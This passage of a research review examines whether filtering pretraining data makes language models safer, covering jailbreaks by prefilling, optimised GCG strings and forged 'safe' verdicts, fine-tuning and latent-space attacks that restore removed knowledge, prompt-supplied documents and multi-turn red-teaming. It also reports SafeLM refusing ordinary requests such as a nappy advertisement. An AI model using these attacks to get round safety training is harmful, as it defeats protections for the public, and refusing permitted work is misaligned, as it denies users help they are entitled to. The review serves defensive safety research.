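or 4.9 points. The gap is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Both models faced the same requests, which may make the comparison somewhat more precise than this, but the study gives no margin of error for these rates.

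Strong steering also does more damage to the toxic-data model's ability to predict ordinary text, as the toxicity tests showed. A less coherent model may produce fewer harmful answers simply because it produces fewer good answers of any kind. The study's main text doesn't explain how the researchers decided whether a completion was harmful, so it's hard to know how they counted garbled ones. Li and colleagues conclude cautiously that toxic pretraining "can harden models against adversarial inputs". The experiment is consistent with that but too small to establish it.

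O'Brien and colleagues cite this study as evidence that filtered models are sometimes less robust *after safety fine-tuning*. But the jailbreak test used steering to correct the models, not fine-tuning, and the study tested its fine-tuned models only for toxicity.

### Training a model to check its own text

The artificial drug world led Li and colleagues to a different approach, which they call *Safety Reflection Pretraining*. They argue that if a model can work out harmful answers from safe text, developers should also train it to notice when its own writing becomes harmful.

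The researchers divide each pretraining document into segments of up to about 100 words, keeping sentences whole where possible. A small safety classifier labels each segment as "Safe" or as "Unsafe" with a category, such as violence, and the researchers insert the label right after the segment. After an unsafe segment, they also insert a marker that ends the text, so the model learns to stop there.

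They then add the same verdicts to the example answers used in post-training, and start each answer with a verdict on the user's request. The finished model writes a verdict on the request before it replies, and on its own reply every few sentences. One prefilling test gave the model the opening of an answer about breaking into cars. The model continued for a few words, labelled its own text as an illegal act, and stopped.

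These verdicts always come after the text being judged and work with ordinary sampling, whereas SafeLM's harmfulness tags appear at random positions and depend on SafeBeam.

Li and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They added the verdicts in pretraining, in post-training, in both or in neither. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model tended to comply with. AdvBench and DirectHarm4 are collections of harmful requests, and the prefilling test used a third collection.

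| Verdicts added in | Prefilled replies | GCG on AdvBench | GCG on DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.24% | 35.70% | 21.19% |
| Pretraining only | 65.45% | 60.15% | 22.37% |
| Post-training only | 17.68% | 7.41% | 4.89% |
| Both stages | 7.47% | 1.56% | 2.89% |

The full method gave the lowest rates, but most of the reduction came from post-training. Under prefilling, verdicts in post-training alone lowered the rate by 46.6 points, and adding them to pretraining lowered it by another 10.2. Verdicts in pretraining alone didn't help, and on AdvBench they made the model much more vulnerable. The researchers attribute this to the difference between the two stages' data, since a model that learns to check web pages doesn't automatically check its answers in a conversation.

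Including verdicts in pretraining made the model better at recognising harmful text. The model with verdicts at both stages caught 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the model that had them only in post-training, though it raised slightly more false alarms. Frequent checking also seems to help. In smaller, 360-million-parameter models, the rate under prefilling rose from 21% with 100-word segments to 39% with 300-word segments, presumably because the model can write more of a harmful answer before the first check.

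An attacker who knows about the method might have a higher success rate than these. In the artificial drug world, the researchers tried starting the reply with a forged verdict of "safe". This worked on 7.6% of harmful questions, while a neutral opening worked on 3.6%. In a harder version of the task, where drugs act through an intermediate change in the body, the forged verdict worked on 16.8% and the neutral opening on 0.4%. The prefilled replies in the main experiment contained only the beginning of a harmful answer, without a forged verdict.

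Li and colleagues also tested SafeLM. Like their own model without verdicts, it had an ASR near zero on direct requests but failed often under both prefilling and optimised prompts. They take this as evidence that filtering and rewriting data are not enough, which seems right. But the comparison can't show whether filtering helps, because every model in it trained on filtered text, including the one without verdicts, which used FineWeb-Edu. SafeLM also trained on about six times as many tokens.

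SafeLM's failures under attack are more striking because it was also the most likely of the models to refuse ordinary tasks. It refused to write an advertisement for nappies, saying it couldn't promote children's products. It scored about 13% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 27% for the model without verdicts, and the researchers attribute the gap to refusals of harmless requests. Yet when they wrote the start of SafeLM's reply, it continued with a numbered list of steps for evading tax.

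### What counts as a successful jailbreak?

In another test, SafeLM received a request for instructions on breaking into a government database, followed by an optimised string. It replied that one would need the right credentials, then navigate the database and make unauthorised changes. SafeLM complied but gave no usable instructions, so whether the attack counts as successful depends on the grader.

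*Beyond Safe Data* used a language model as the judge and instructed it to count vague or very short answers, and any expression of willingness to help, as successful attacks. The judge in Maini and colleagues' own tests of SafeLM did not count vague answers. The first judge would probably have counted the database reply as a success, while the second would probably not have. SafeLM's higher ASR in the later study is therefore due partly to stronger attacks and partly to a stricter standard for the model.

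Graders measure at least three things: whether the reply contains no refusal, whether it attempts to comply, and whether it gives correct help. The table shows how four kinds of reply would score on each.

| Reply to a harmful request | No stock refusal | Attempts to comply | Gives correct help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated or incoherent text | Yes | No | No |
| Willing, but empty or wrong | Yes | Yes | No |
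| "I'm sorry", then accurate instructions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accurate instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Li and colleagues report the first two measures, and for their model without verdicts, the choice of measure changes which test gives the worse result. Under optimised prompts, 89.93% of its replies to DirectHarm4 contained no stock refusal, compared with 33.93% on AdvBench. But 21.19% of its replies to DirectHarm4 attempted to comply, compared with 35.70% on AdvBench.

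On DirectHarm4, more than two thirds of the replies neither refused nor complied. On AdvBench, there were more replies that complied than replies without a refusal phrase, so at least a few must have included a refusal phrase and still complied.

Neither measure tests whether the help would work. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a second judge to identify replies that resemble harmful content in form but contain nothing a person could act on. The GPT-4o grader that O'Brien and colleagues used on the SafeLM models also scores correctness, although a language model can only estimate whether instructions would work.

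These differences may help explain why the SafeLM models were fairly resistant to optimised prompts in one study and failed often in the other. O'Brien and colleagues gave weight to correctness and searched for one string to work on every request, which is harder than finding a separate string for each. Li and colleagues counted any tendency to comply and don't describe their strings as universal. The two groups may also have tested different versions of SafeLM.

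The grading rule matters most for filters that target knowledge, because these filters may affect only the third measure. O'Brien and colleagues point out in their blog post that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help with one, even if it never refuses. If such a model agreed to 90 out of 100 requests for weapon instructions and got all of them wrong, its ASR would be 90% by either of the first two measures and 0% by the third. A developer who looked only at refusals would conclude that the filter had failed.

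The opposite mistake is also possible. A knowledge filter can nearly eliminate correct help on the subject it covers while leaving the model just as willing to write threats or plan a fraud, which take little specialist knowledge. We can't tell from the filtered biology models how often this happens, because O'Brien and colleagues never turned them into assistants and tested only whether their answers were correct. Finding out would require giving a filtered and an unfiltered model the same safety tuning, attacking both, and reporting all three measures for requests inside and outside the filtered subject.

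## How much fine-tuning brings the removed behaviour back?

Fine-tuning, unlike jailbreak prompts, changes a model's weights, and the amount needed to bring back what a filter removed varies widely. Models whose training data had been filtered for biology content still scored below the unfiltered model after fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens of text on the missing subject. SafeLM, whose developers filtered and rewrote harmful text, complied with more than three quarters of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 330 examples.

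### Hidden or absent?

Researchers also fine-tune models that outsiders will never be able to train, because doing so can show whether an ability is missing or only suppressed. Restoring a suppressed ability usually takes much less training than teaching a new one.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed how similar the two cases can look. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. Korean stood in for dangerous knowledge, so the second model represents one trained on perfectly filtered data. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages.

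They measured how closely the predictions matched with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to each possible next token x. The result is zero only if the two models agree completely. If the original gives two tokens a 50% chance each and the copy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51.

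The divergence fell almost to zero, so the bilingual model now behaved like one that had never seen Korean. But when the researchers trained it and the English-only model on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned much faster. They also trained a new model from random weights to copy the same predictions, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. A second experiment showed the same pattern, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills and addition and subtraction as the wanted ones.

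A model can match a filtered one almost perfectly on ordinary text and still regain most of the unwanted ability after a little fine-tuning. Tests that only prompt the model would miss this.

Some recovery under attack is therefore normal. The English-only model also learned Korean, but more slowly. Any model that can learn biology can learn the part of biology that a filter removed, so no filter can keep that knowledge out permanently. Researchers can show only that a model resisted a certain amount of training, and how its resistance compares with that of a model that never had the knowledge.

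### Ten thousand steps of biology

O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest of these attacks, training their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 24,453 biology papers. Both their filter's keywords and the WMDP-Bio test questions had come from these papers, so the attack trained the models on the test's source material.

The papers yielded about 80,000 passages of up to 2,048 tokens. Each training step used 16 passages, and the researchers went through the whole set twice:

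2 × 80,000 / 16 = 10,000 steps

The fine-tuning used about 305 million tokens, roughly 1/1,800 of the text the models saw in pretraining. An attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, a tiny fraction of the computing used in pretraining.

The researchers attacked each model four times. Two attacks adjusted all of the model's weights. The other two used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheaper method that freezes each large matrix of weights W and trains only a small correction to it:

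W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B could have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A could have 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, B and A would contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as W.

Before the attack, the strong-filter model scored about 35% on the robust multiple-choice questions and 24% on the cloze test, which hides the answer options. The unfiltered model scored 43% and 36%. The filtered models learned some of the missing material during the attack, but after 10,000 steps they still scored below the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues put the filtered models' resistance at more than ten times that of the best post-training safeguards, which attackers can typically undo within several hundred steps.

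The published curves average the four attacks, which favours the filter because a real attacker needs only the best one. Lee and colleagues instead tried several training settings and reported the most successful attack at each point. In a side experiment, O'Brien and colleagues found that a small change in the settings made their attacks slightly more effective, and they acknowledge that a better attack could recover more of the removed behaviour.

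The side experiment tested whether false information would make relearning even harder. A language model rewrote the biology papers in two ways. One version changed technical details in ways a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other replaced the content with a jumble of school-level cell biology. The researchers added the rewritten papers to the last stage of a filtered model's pretraining.

The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions. On the other tests they didn't help, and they often raised the filtered models' scores. False facts shouldn't teach a model true ones, so the researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language and therefore better at guessing. The main attack could have the same effect, so some of the recovered score may come from better guessing rather than recovered knowledge.

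### Training on text that has nothing to do with biology

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the attack with the same settings but replaced the biology papers with Wikipedia articles from the WikiText dataset. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change, but models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, quickly regained their scores.

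Fine-tuning on general encyclopedia articles gives better evidence about hidden knowledge than the larger attack, which uses thousands of virology papers. A model that improves after training on the papers may have recovered old knowledge or learned something new. The encyclopedia articles contain very little that would help with WMDP-Bio, so a model that improves after training on them must already have had most of the knowledge. The test shows that circuit breaking left the knowledge in place, and it gives no sign of hidden knowledge in the filtered models.

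A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could also remove the circuit breaking by accident, much as training on school mathematics undid SafeLM's refusals. To bring back the removed behaviour in a filtered model, the company would have to train it on the missing subject.

Circuit breaking may still be worth adding to a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with both might be slightly harder to fine-tune than one with filtering alone, and that it resisted some other attacks better. But none of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with prompts that supplied the relevant passage.

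### Attacks on internal activations

An attacker with a copy of the model can also use a *latent-space attack*, which alters the activations while the model reads a prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the activations at five depths that would make the model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes while it answered the test questions. This attack used 64 steps of optimisation and is much smaller than the fine-tuning one.

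Latent-space attacks worked surprisingly well on the filtered models with multiple-choice questions, but not with cloze questions. This was the only tampering test where the filtered models weren't the most resistant. Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which prepares a model for this kind of disturbance, did better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions but worse on the cloze questions.

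The researchers suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. Tricks such as preferring the longest or most detailed option work only if the model sees the options together, which it never does in a cloze test. If the attack had uncovered real knowledge of biology, the cloze scores should have risen too.

That explanation is plausible, but O'Brien and colleagues call it speculation. A floor effect on the cloze test could also hide some recovered knowledge. Researchers could check by optimising the attack on multiple-choice history questions and then testing it on biology. If biology scores still rose, the attack would have to be improving the model's test-taking.

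### Is 305 million tokens a lot?

O'Brien et al. compared their attack with those in ten earlier studies of language models with at least a billion parameters. The table shows their attack and four of the earlier ones, from Che et al., Łucki et al., Qi et al. and Tamirisa et al. The last column is the number of steps times the number of examples per step, so an example is counted again each time the model trains on it.

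| Study | Different examples | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 500 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The figures for the earlier studies are the largest reported for any of their experiments, and may not all come from the same experiment. The last column is therefore an upper limit for those studies.

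By this count, the new attack was the largest on the list, with more than three times the steps of the next longest and two and a half times the examples processed. The claim of a tenfold improvement compares how much training the safeguards withstood, not how long the attacks ran, and some earlier researchers kept training long after their attacks had succeeded. O'Brien and colleagues also mention that Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran extensive fine-tuning attacks at around the same time, but published no figures that would allow a comparison.

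The fine-tuning budget is small in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the computer, code and skill to run several thousand more for little extra money. Even 100,000 steps would use far less computing than pretraining did, and the experiment doesn't show what effect that much fine-tuning would have.

They think good data may be harder to get than computing power. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a suitable training set and would need considerable help from experts. The WMDP datasets and test questions, which cover only harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to create.

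This argument is reasonable but hard to quantify. The $200,000 paid for the questions as well as the documents, and an attacker doesn't need the questions. But real hazardous material is presumably much harder to find and check than published papers on related subjects. O'Brien and colleagues say that the relationship between the effort put into a dataset and its effect on the model isn't well understood.

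Repeating the attack with, say, 1%, 10% and 100% of the papers would be a useful first step. If 1% restored nearly as much of the removed behaviour as the full set, the need to collect data would be a weak barrier to an attacker. The number of tokens alone can't show how strong that barrier is, because a model may learn more from one good review article than from a hundred papers on narrow topics.

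A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights therefore has to consider who might attack it. In the ICLR version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as a useful part of managing the risk, which they note depends partly on the resources and goals of outsiders. Filtering could stop someone with a rented computer and a few hundred documents, but nobody has shown that it would stop a well-funded laboratory, which could also start from a different model.

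### Harmful behaviour returns much sooner

Filtering gave much less protection when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the two SafeLM models they had also tried to jailbreak. They trained both the standard and the filtered model on 3,900 harmful requests with harmful answers. Training took five passes through the set and 1,218 steps, about an eighth as many as in the biology attack. On average, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the standard one, and not consistently. Circuit breaking was effective on both models.

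In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues found that an even smaller set of examples could undo a model's safety training. They fine-tuned SafeLM, their own baseline, and their reflection model, which regularly writes a verdict on whether its own text is safe. For the harmful fine-tuning, they made several passes over the 330 examples. They tested the models on DirectHarm4, a separate collection of harmful requests, and counted any answer that tended to comply.

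After fine-tuning aimed at removing safety, the baseline and SafeLM both had an attack success rate (ASR) above 75%. With SafeBeam, which discards drafts likely to be harmful, SafeLM's ASR was still above 60%. SafeBeam had kept SafeLM's ASR low after training on mathematics in its developers' own tests, so it seems to protect much better against the effects of harmless data than against this kind of fine-tuning.

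As in the jailbreak tests, comparing these two models doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. The results do show that filtering and rewriting together left SafeLM easy to attack in this way.

The reflection model did far better, with an ASR of 7.00% after harmful training and 0.00% after training on GSM8K mathematics problems. But the researchers assumed that the company providing the model controls both the fine-tuning and how people use the model afterwards, which allowed two precautions. For every model they tested, they mixed about 30 of the original post-training examples into the customer's data. They also started each of the reflection model's replies with the marker that opens a verdict, which prompted the model to check itself.

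Someone who downloads the weights can skip both steps. The results then look very different.

| Who controls training and use | ASR after mathematics | ASR after harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | 0.00% | 7.00% |
| User | 20.75% | 79.50% |

Without the provider's precautions, the reflection model was about as unsafe after harmful training as the baseline and SafeLM, although those two had the benefit of the added examples. The main problem is that the model stops writing verdicts when it is trained on data that contains none. In one published example, it gives a short, rather confused tutorial on computer viruses without any verdicts. Adding to each verdict a short hint about how neighbouring passages connect helped against jailbreaks but not against harmful training.

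The researchers removed both precautions at once, so it isn't clear which one had more effect. This would be useful to know, because the opening marker takes no effort to add, while mixing in examples requires control over the customer's training run.

Putting verdicts into pretraining had some lasting effect. Li and colleagues compared the full method with a version that had verdicts only in post-training. With the provider's precautions in place, both withstood the mathematics training. Under harmful training, the post-training-only model quickly lost the habit, while the model that had learned it from pretraining onwards kept it much longer. What a model learns in pretraining can therefore make a later correction more durable, at least while the provider controls how people train and use the model.

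The difference between 330 examples and 305 million tokens fits O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between propensities and knowledge. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues' judge counted mere willingness to help, while the biology models had to choose correct answers. If the judge had required accurate instructions, the 330 examples would probably have looked less effective.

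### A filter that leaves the facts behind

The artificial world of invented drugs helps explain why some filters withstand fine-tuning and others don't. There, Li and colleagues used a narrow filter that removed statements leading from a dangerous effect to a drug but kept the same facts stated from drug to effect.

The models, which had all learned to refuse dangerous questions of the form "which drug produces this effect?", were then fine-tuned on versions where every effect was harmless. After this training, the filtered model named a correct drug for 43.20% of the dangerous questions, and the model that had trained on rewritten warnings did so for 62.00%.

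The fine-tuning data never mentioned a dangerous effect, so the model must have worked out the answers from what it learned in pretraining. With the stricter filter, which removed every mention of a dangerous effect, the rate stayed close to zero, as it had under jailbreaks.

The filters in the biology study resemble the stricter filter, which may largely explain why the biology models held up under fine-tuning. But even narrowly filtered text can support a good defence. The reflection model was also trained on this text, with verdicts added, and its rate after the harmless training was 2.20%.

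The fine-tuning questions had exactly the same form as the harmful ones, which probably made it easier for the models to generalise from answering one to answering the other. WikiText is much less similar to questions about biological threats.

### Removing knowledge after training

If filtering resists fine-tuning because the unwanted knowledge was never in the weights, a developer might get the same benefit by moving the wanted knowledge into new weights. Lee and colleagues tested this with *distillation*, in which one model learns to copy another's predictions.

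They first suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with three existing methods of *unlearning*:

- **Gradient difference** trains the model to predict Korean badly and English well.
- **Maximising entropy** trains it to treat every possible next token in Korean text as equally likely.
- **Representation misdirection** pushes its internal activations on Korean text in a random direction.

All three suppressed models regained Korean quickly under attack. The researchers then trained a new model, starting from random weights, to copy each one. The copies relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the model that had never seen it. Apparently the copies acquired the suppressed models' behaviour but not the knowledge of Korean that those models still had.

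The result depends on how cleanly the first model unlearned before it was copied. In the arithmetic experiment, representation misdirection left the model with 62% accuracy on the wanted skills and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, while maximising entropy left it with 80% and 1.3%. Copying the representation misdirection model still helped, but gave less protection than copying the maximum entropy one.

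Training a new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They replaced the suppressed model's weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how far to move from the old weights. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 none of the old weights remain. The damaged model then learned to copy the suppressed one. More damage made the unwanted skill harder to recover but took more computing to repair. At its strongest, this method matched the resistance of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the computing needed to retrain from scratch.

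Distillation also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to judge every document. Lee and colleagues consider precise filtering impractical at the scale of modern datasets. O'Brien and colleagues' filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for a model, which suggests that this view is too pessimistic, at least for a well-defined subject. For a developer about to train a new model, filtering therefore seems to require less computation than distillation. Distillation is more attractive when the model already exists or the developer was already planning to make a smaller copy of it.

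The comparison with filtering used small models, short attacks of 500 steps, and skills that are unusually easy to separate. A computer can tell Korean from English almost without error, but dangerous biology has no such clear boundary with other biology. Lee and colleagues also report that their method made unlearning more robust on the WMDP benchmark. A direct test would apply unlearning to one of the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter biology models, distil it, and then fine-tune the distilled copy and a filtered model for the same 10,000 steps.

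## What if the missing content is supplied in the conversation?

Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but a user can put the missing facts in the prompt. This takes far less effort than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models on thousands of biology papers restored only part of the knowledge they had missed. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the same models answered questions about it almost as well as the unfiltered model.

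### Reading instead of remembering

A language model predicts each token from its weights and the preceding text. Suppose a filter has removed every mention of a certain river's length from the training data. If a user pastes in "The river is 212 kilometres long" and asks for the length, the model only has to match the question to the sentence and copy the number. It learned to do this from millions of documents on other subjects, and a topic filter, such as one aimed at virology, leaves nearly all of them in place.

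A chat assistant normally receives the whole conversation each time it replies, so it makes little difference whether the missing fact comes from a document, a search tool or an earlier message from the user. Few-shot prompts also add text, but they contain answers to questions other than the attacker's.

O'Brien and colleagues were thinking mainly of AI agents, which often search the web and read what they find. They also cite Yu and colleagues, who found that models with retrieval tools often fail to behave safely. That separate problem concerns the model's propensities and could arise even if the search results contained nothing hazardous.

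### The open-book test

To measure how well filtered models use supplied facts, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers behind WMDP-Bio into 1,000 four-option questions. Each question had to make sense without mentioning the paper. The researchers chose the letter of the correct answer in advance and told Claude to try not to make that answer the longest, the flaw that makes WMDP-Bio easy to guess.

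The models answered each question both without the abstract (closed-book) and with it (open-book). The filtered models scored close to chance closed-book, but did much better open-book and nearly matched the unfiltered model. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best results may come from combining the abstract with knowledge in the weights, which the filtered models have less of.

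The instructions to Claude make this more plausible. The researchers describe the questions as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, but their prompt asked Claude for a challenging, PhD-level question that takes deep understanding and solid background knowledge to answer. If Claude followed that instruction, some questions would be hard to answer from the abstract alone. Having non-experts try the open-book questions would separate those that only test reading from those that need background knowledge. Comparing the models on each group would then show whether the filtered models fall behind only on the second.

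The test is easy for the attacker in one respect, because the prompt always contains the right passage and nothing misleading. A real search returns irrelevant and contradictory pages, and somebody has to choose the search terms. A filtered model may be worse at choosing terms and judging sources, because both take some knowledge of the subject. The experiment shows that filtered models can use a fact they are given, but not that they would find it. Researchers could test how well they find facts by giving filtered and unfiltered models the same search tool and library of papers.

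### Adding circuit breaking

Circuit breaking also acts on hazardous text in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues added it to the filtered models, it blocked much of the gain from the abstract. The models often failed to pick the right answer even though it was in the prompt.

Filtering and circuit breaking are worth combining because each resists an attack that the other does not. Filtering resists fine-tuning, and circuit breaking resists a passage supplied in the conversation.

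None of the defences, including the combination of filtering and circuit breaking, withstood fine-tuning followed by open-book questions. This is probably because fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking and leaves a filtered model that can read the supplied text normally. The filter's resistance to fine-tuning then helps little, because the attacker no longer needs the model to remember the missing content.

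The combined attack may also be easy to carry out. Training on encyclopedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking in the unfiltered model. If it also works on the combined models, an attacker would need no biology data for the fine-tuning, only the passage for the prompt. Repeating the combined attack with only encyclopedia text for the fine-tuning would test this.

Only a company that keeps the weights to itself and sells no fine-tuning service can rule this attack out.

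### Would a person gain much from the model?

O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who can give the model a search tool could use the tool directly. The model would then offer limited *uplift*, meaning help beyond what the attacker could already get.

This argument is convincing for simple look-ups, because someone who already has the abstract that answers a question doesn't need a model to read it out. It is less convincing when the task involves combining twenty papers, adapting a method to different equipment, or working out why an experiment failed. A model that reads well could save a novice a lot of time on such tasks, even if every fact it used came from the prompt. The open-book questions each draw on a single paper, so they provide little evidence about these harder tasks. To measure uplift, researchers would have to give one group of people the documents and another group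 the documents plus the filtered model, then compare what the groups achieve.

O'Brien and colleagues also see an advantage in the result, because a provider could filter hazardous knowledge out of a model, store it in a separate database, and connect the database only for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory, for example, could discuss the relevant virology with the model, while users without access to the database could not.

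This works only for models that stay on the provider's computers, and it controls only the provider's own database. An untrusted user could still paste in papers from elsewhere, so the arrangement protects hard-to-find material much better than material in public journals.

It also conflicts with circuit breaking, which responds to the text regardless of the user's purpose. A model with circuit breaking would presumably handle the vaccine laboratory's documents as badly as it handles an attacker's. The provider could avoid this by running a second version without circuit breaking for trusted users.

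### Working towards an answer over several messages

In *multi-turn red-teaming*, a tester tries to get a harmful answer through a conversation instead of a single prompt. The tester may hide the purpose, ask for the answer in harmless-looking parts, or build on something the model has already said.

Researchers test models over several turns of conversation less often than one might expect. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports on 22 people who red-team language models, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses. Nineteen worked on single-turn prompts, and only three described multi-turn approaches. One of the three had found that a model could refuse a dangerous request when asked directly but give detailed instructions after a longer conversation that hid the intention.

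No known study compares a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one over a multi-turn conversation. The main filtering studies use single prompts and questions. O'Brien and colleagues skipped chat training because they tested their models this way, so the models would handle long conversations poorly even if tested on them.

Other safety tests do suggest that single requests can be too easy a test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports on two open-weight models released in August 2025. It includes an older test of disallowed requests and a newer one, which OpenAI calls "highly multi-turn", that uses conversations closer to real use. The table shows the share of responses that OpenAI's graders judged unsafe for the larger gpt-oss model and two other OpenAI models.

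| Type of request and test | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit, non-violent: older test | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Illicit, non-violent: newer test | 30.8% | 34.2% | 42.7% |
| Illicit, violent: older test | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Illicit, violent: newer test | 18.3% | 15.5% | 36.7% |

Scores on the older test cluster near the minimum, which can hide differences between the models, while the newer test shows differences of up to 21 percentage points. The length of the conversations may not fully explain this, because OpenAI also designed the newer test to be harder and less straightforward.

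We can learn almost nothing about filtering from these results. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it trained gpt-oss, yet GPT-4o gave twice as many unsafe responses to violent requests as gpt-oss did. The two models differ in many ways, including their safety tuning, and a filter for weapons knowledge may have little effect on how a model responds to requests about ordinary crime.

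The effect of a long conversation on a filtered model probably depends on what the filter removed. If it removed hazardous knowledge, splitting a request into parts wouldn't help the tester unless the parts asked for facts that the filter had left in. But if the tester supplies the missing facts during the conversation, the test becomes open-book, and the filtered model would probably do well.

Filters that remove examples of bad behaviour are less promising here. The filtered SafeLM model was especially vulnerable to few-shot prompts, and a conversation in which the model has already given several slightly harmful answers resembles one. Models filtered this way may therefore be vulnerable to such conversations too, but nobody seems to have tested this.

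In a matched test with long conversations, graders should credit the tested model only with correct information that the tester hadn't already supplied. Testers often use a second language model to run the attack, and if that model can answer virology questions, its messages may contain the answer.

### What OpenAI removed from gpt-oss

The gpt-oss models are a useful case because they are much larger than the models in the filtering studies and OpenAI tested one of them with both fine-tuning and web search. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion parameters and uses about 5.1 billion of them for each token.

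OpenAI says it filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) add in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. Neither account includes the number of documents the filter removed.

Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than filtering out a subject. Suppose a fact appears in five documents, and each document has an independent chance of removal. The chance that all five disappear is

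0.5^5 ≈ 0.03

if the developer drops half the documents at random, and

0.98^5 ≈ 0.90

with a filter that catches 98% of its targets, as the keyword blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues did on labelled documents. Real documents aren't independent, and OpenAI may have made fewer passes over the data instead of dropping documents, in which case no fact need have disappeared at all.

### Fine-tuning gpt-oss and giving it a browser

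Before gpt-oss-120b was released, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one like it from scratch.

They trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers that the trainer wants. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests brought refusals close to 0% and left general ability intact. For biology, they also trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, and added specialist data. This data included the WMDP questions on biology and chemistry, and laboratory protocols in which gpt-oss had to find errors that another model had inserted.

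The tests measured much more than factual recall. One required long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model scored zero before the extra training because it refused to answer, but afterwards it scored above the approximate expert score of 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, on a test of practical know-how and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below that level too.

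Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to browsing. But browsing hardly helped in their cybersecurity experiments. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing found something useful in only 4%. Most failures there came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools, which a web page can't easily fix. Supplying content seems to help most when missing facts are the main obstacle.

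Wallace's team blocked websites that contained answers to some of the questions, and for one test they had experts write protocols that weren't available online. The model could look up background but usually not the answer itself, so these weren't open-book tests in the sense of O'Brien and colleagues. A real attacker wouldn't have any websites blocked, but there also wouldn't be a published answer key for the attacker's questions.

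### Why the result can't be credited to the filter

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, and even a determined attack left the model below the "High" level. This doesn't show that filtering worked, because an unfiltered gpt-oss might also have stayed below that level. On protocol questions, o3 and the other models in the comparison also scored below the experts, so filtering isn't needed to explain gpt-oss's weakness there.

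Wallace and colleagues tested whether reducing the biology data in gpt-oss's training had an effect. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut in the same way. They first gave o4-mini the same training to stop refusals that they had given gpt-oss. If the cut had mattered, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology than its general ability would suggest. It didn't, and the researchers conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

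The comparison is sensible but weak. The two models differ in more than their biology data, and any other advantage gpt-oss has in biology could have hidden a loss caused by cutting that data. The comparison also mainly tests the halving of the datasets. Wallace and colleagues don't say that o4-mini was trained without the weapons filter, so the result may not be evidence about that filter. Nor does the result contradict the findings of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly every document they could identify on the subject.

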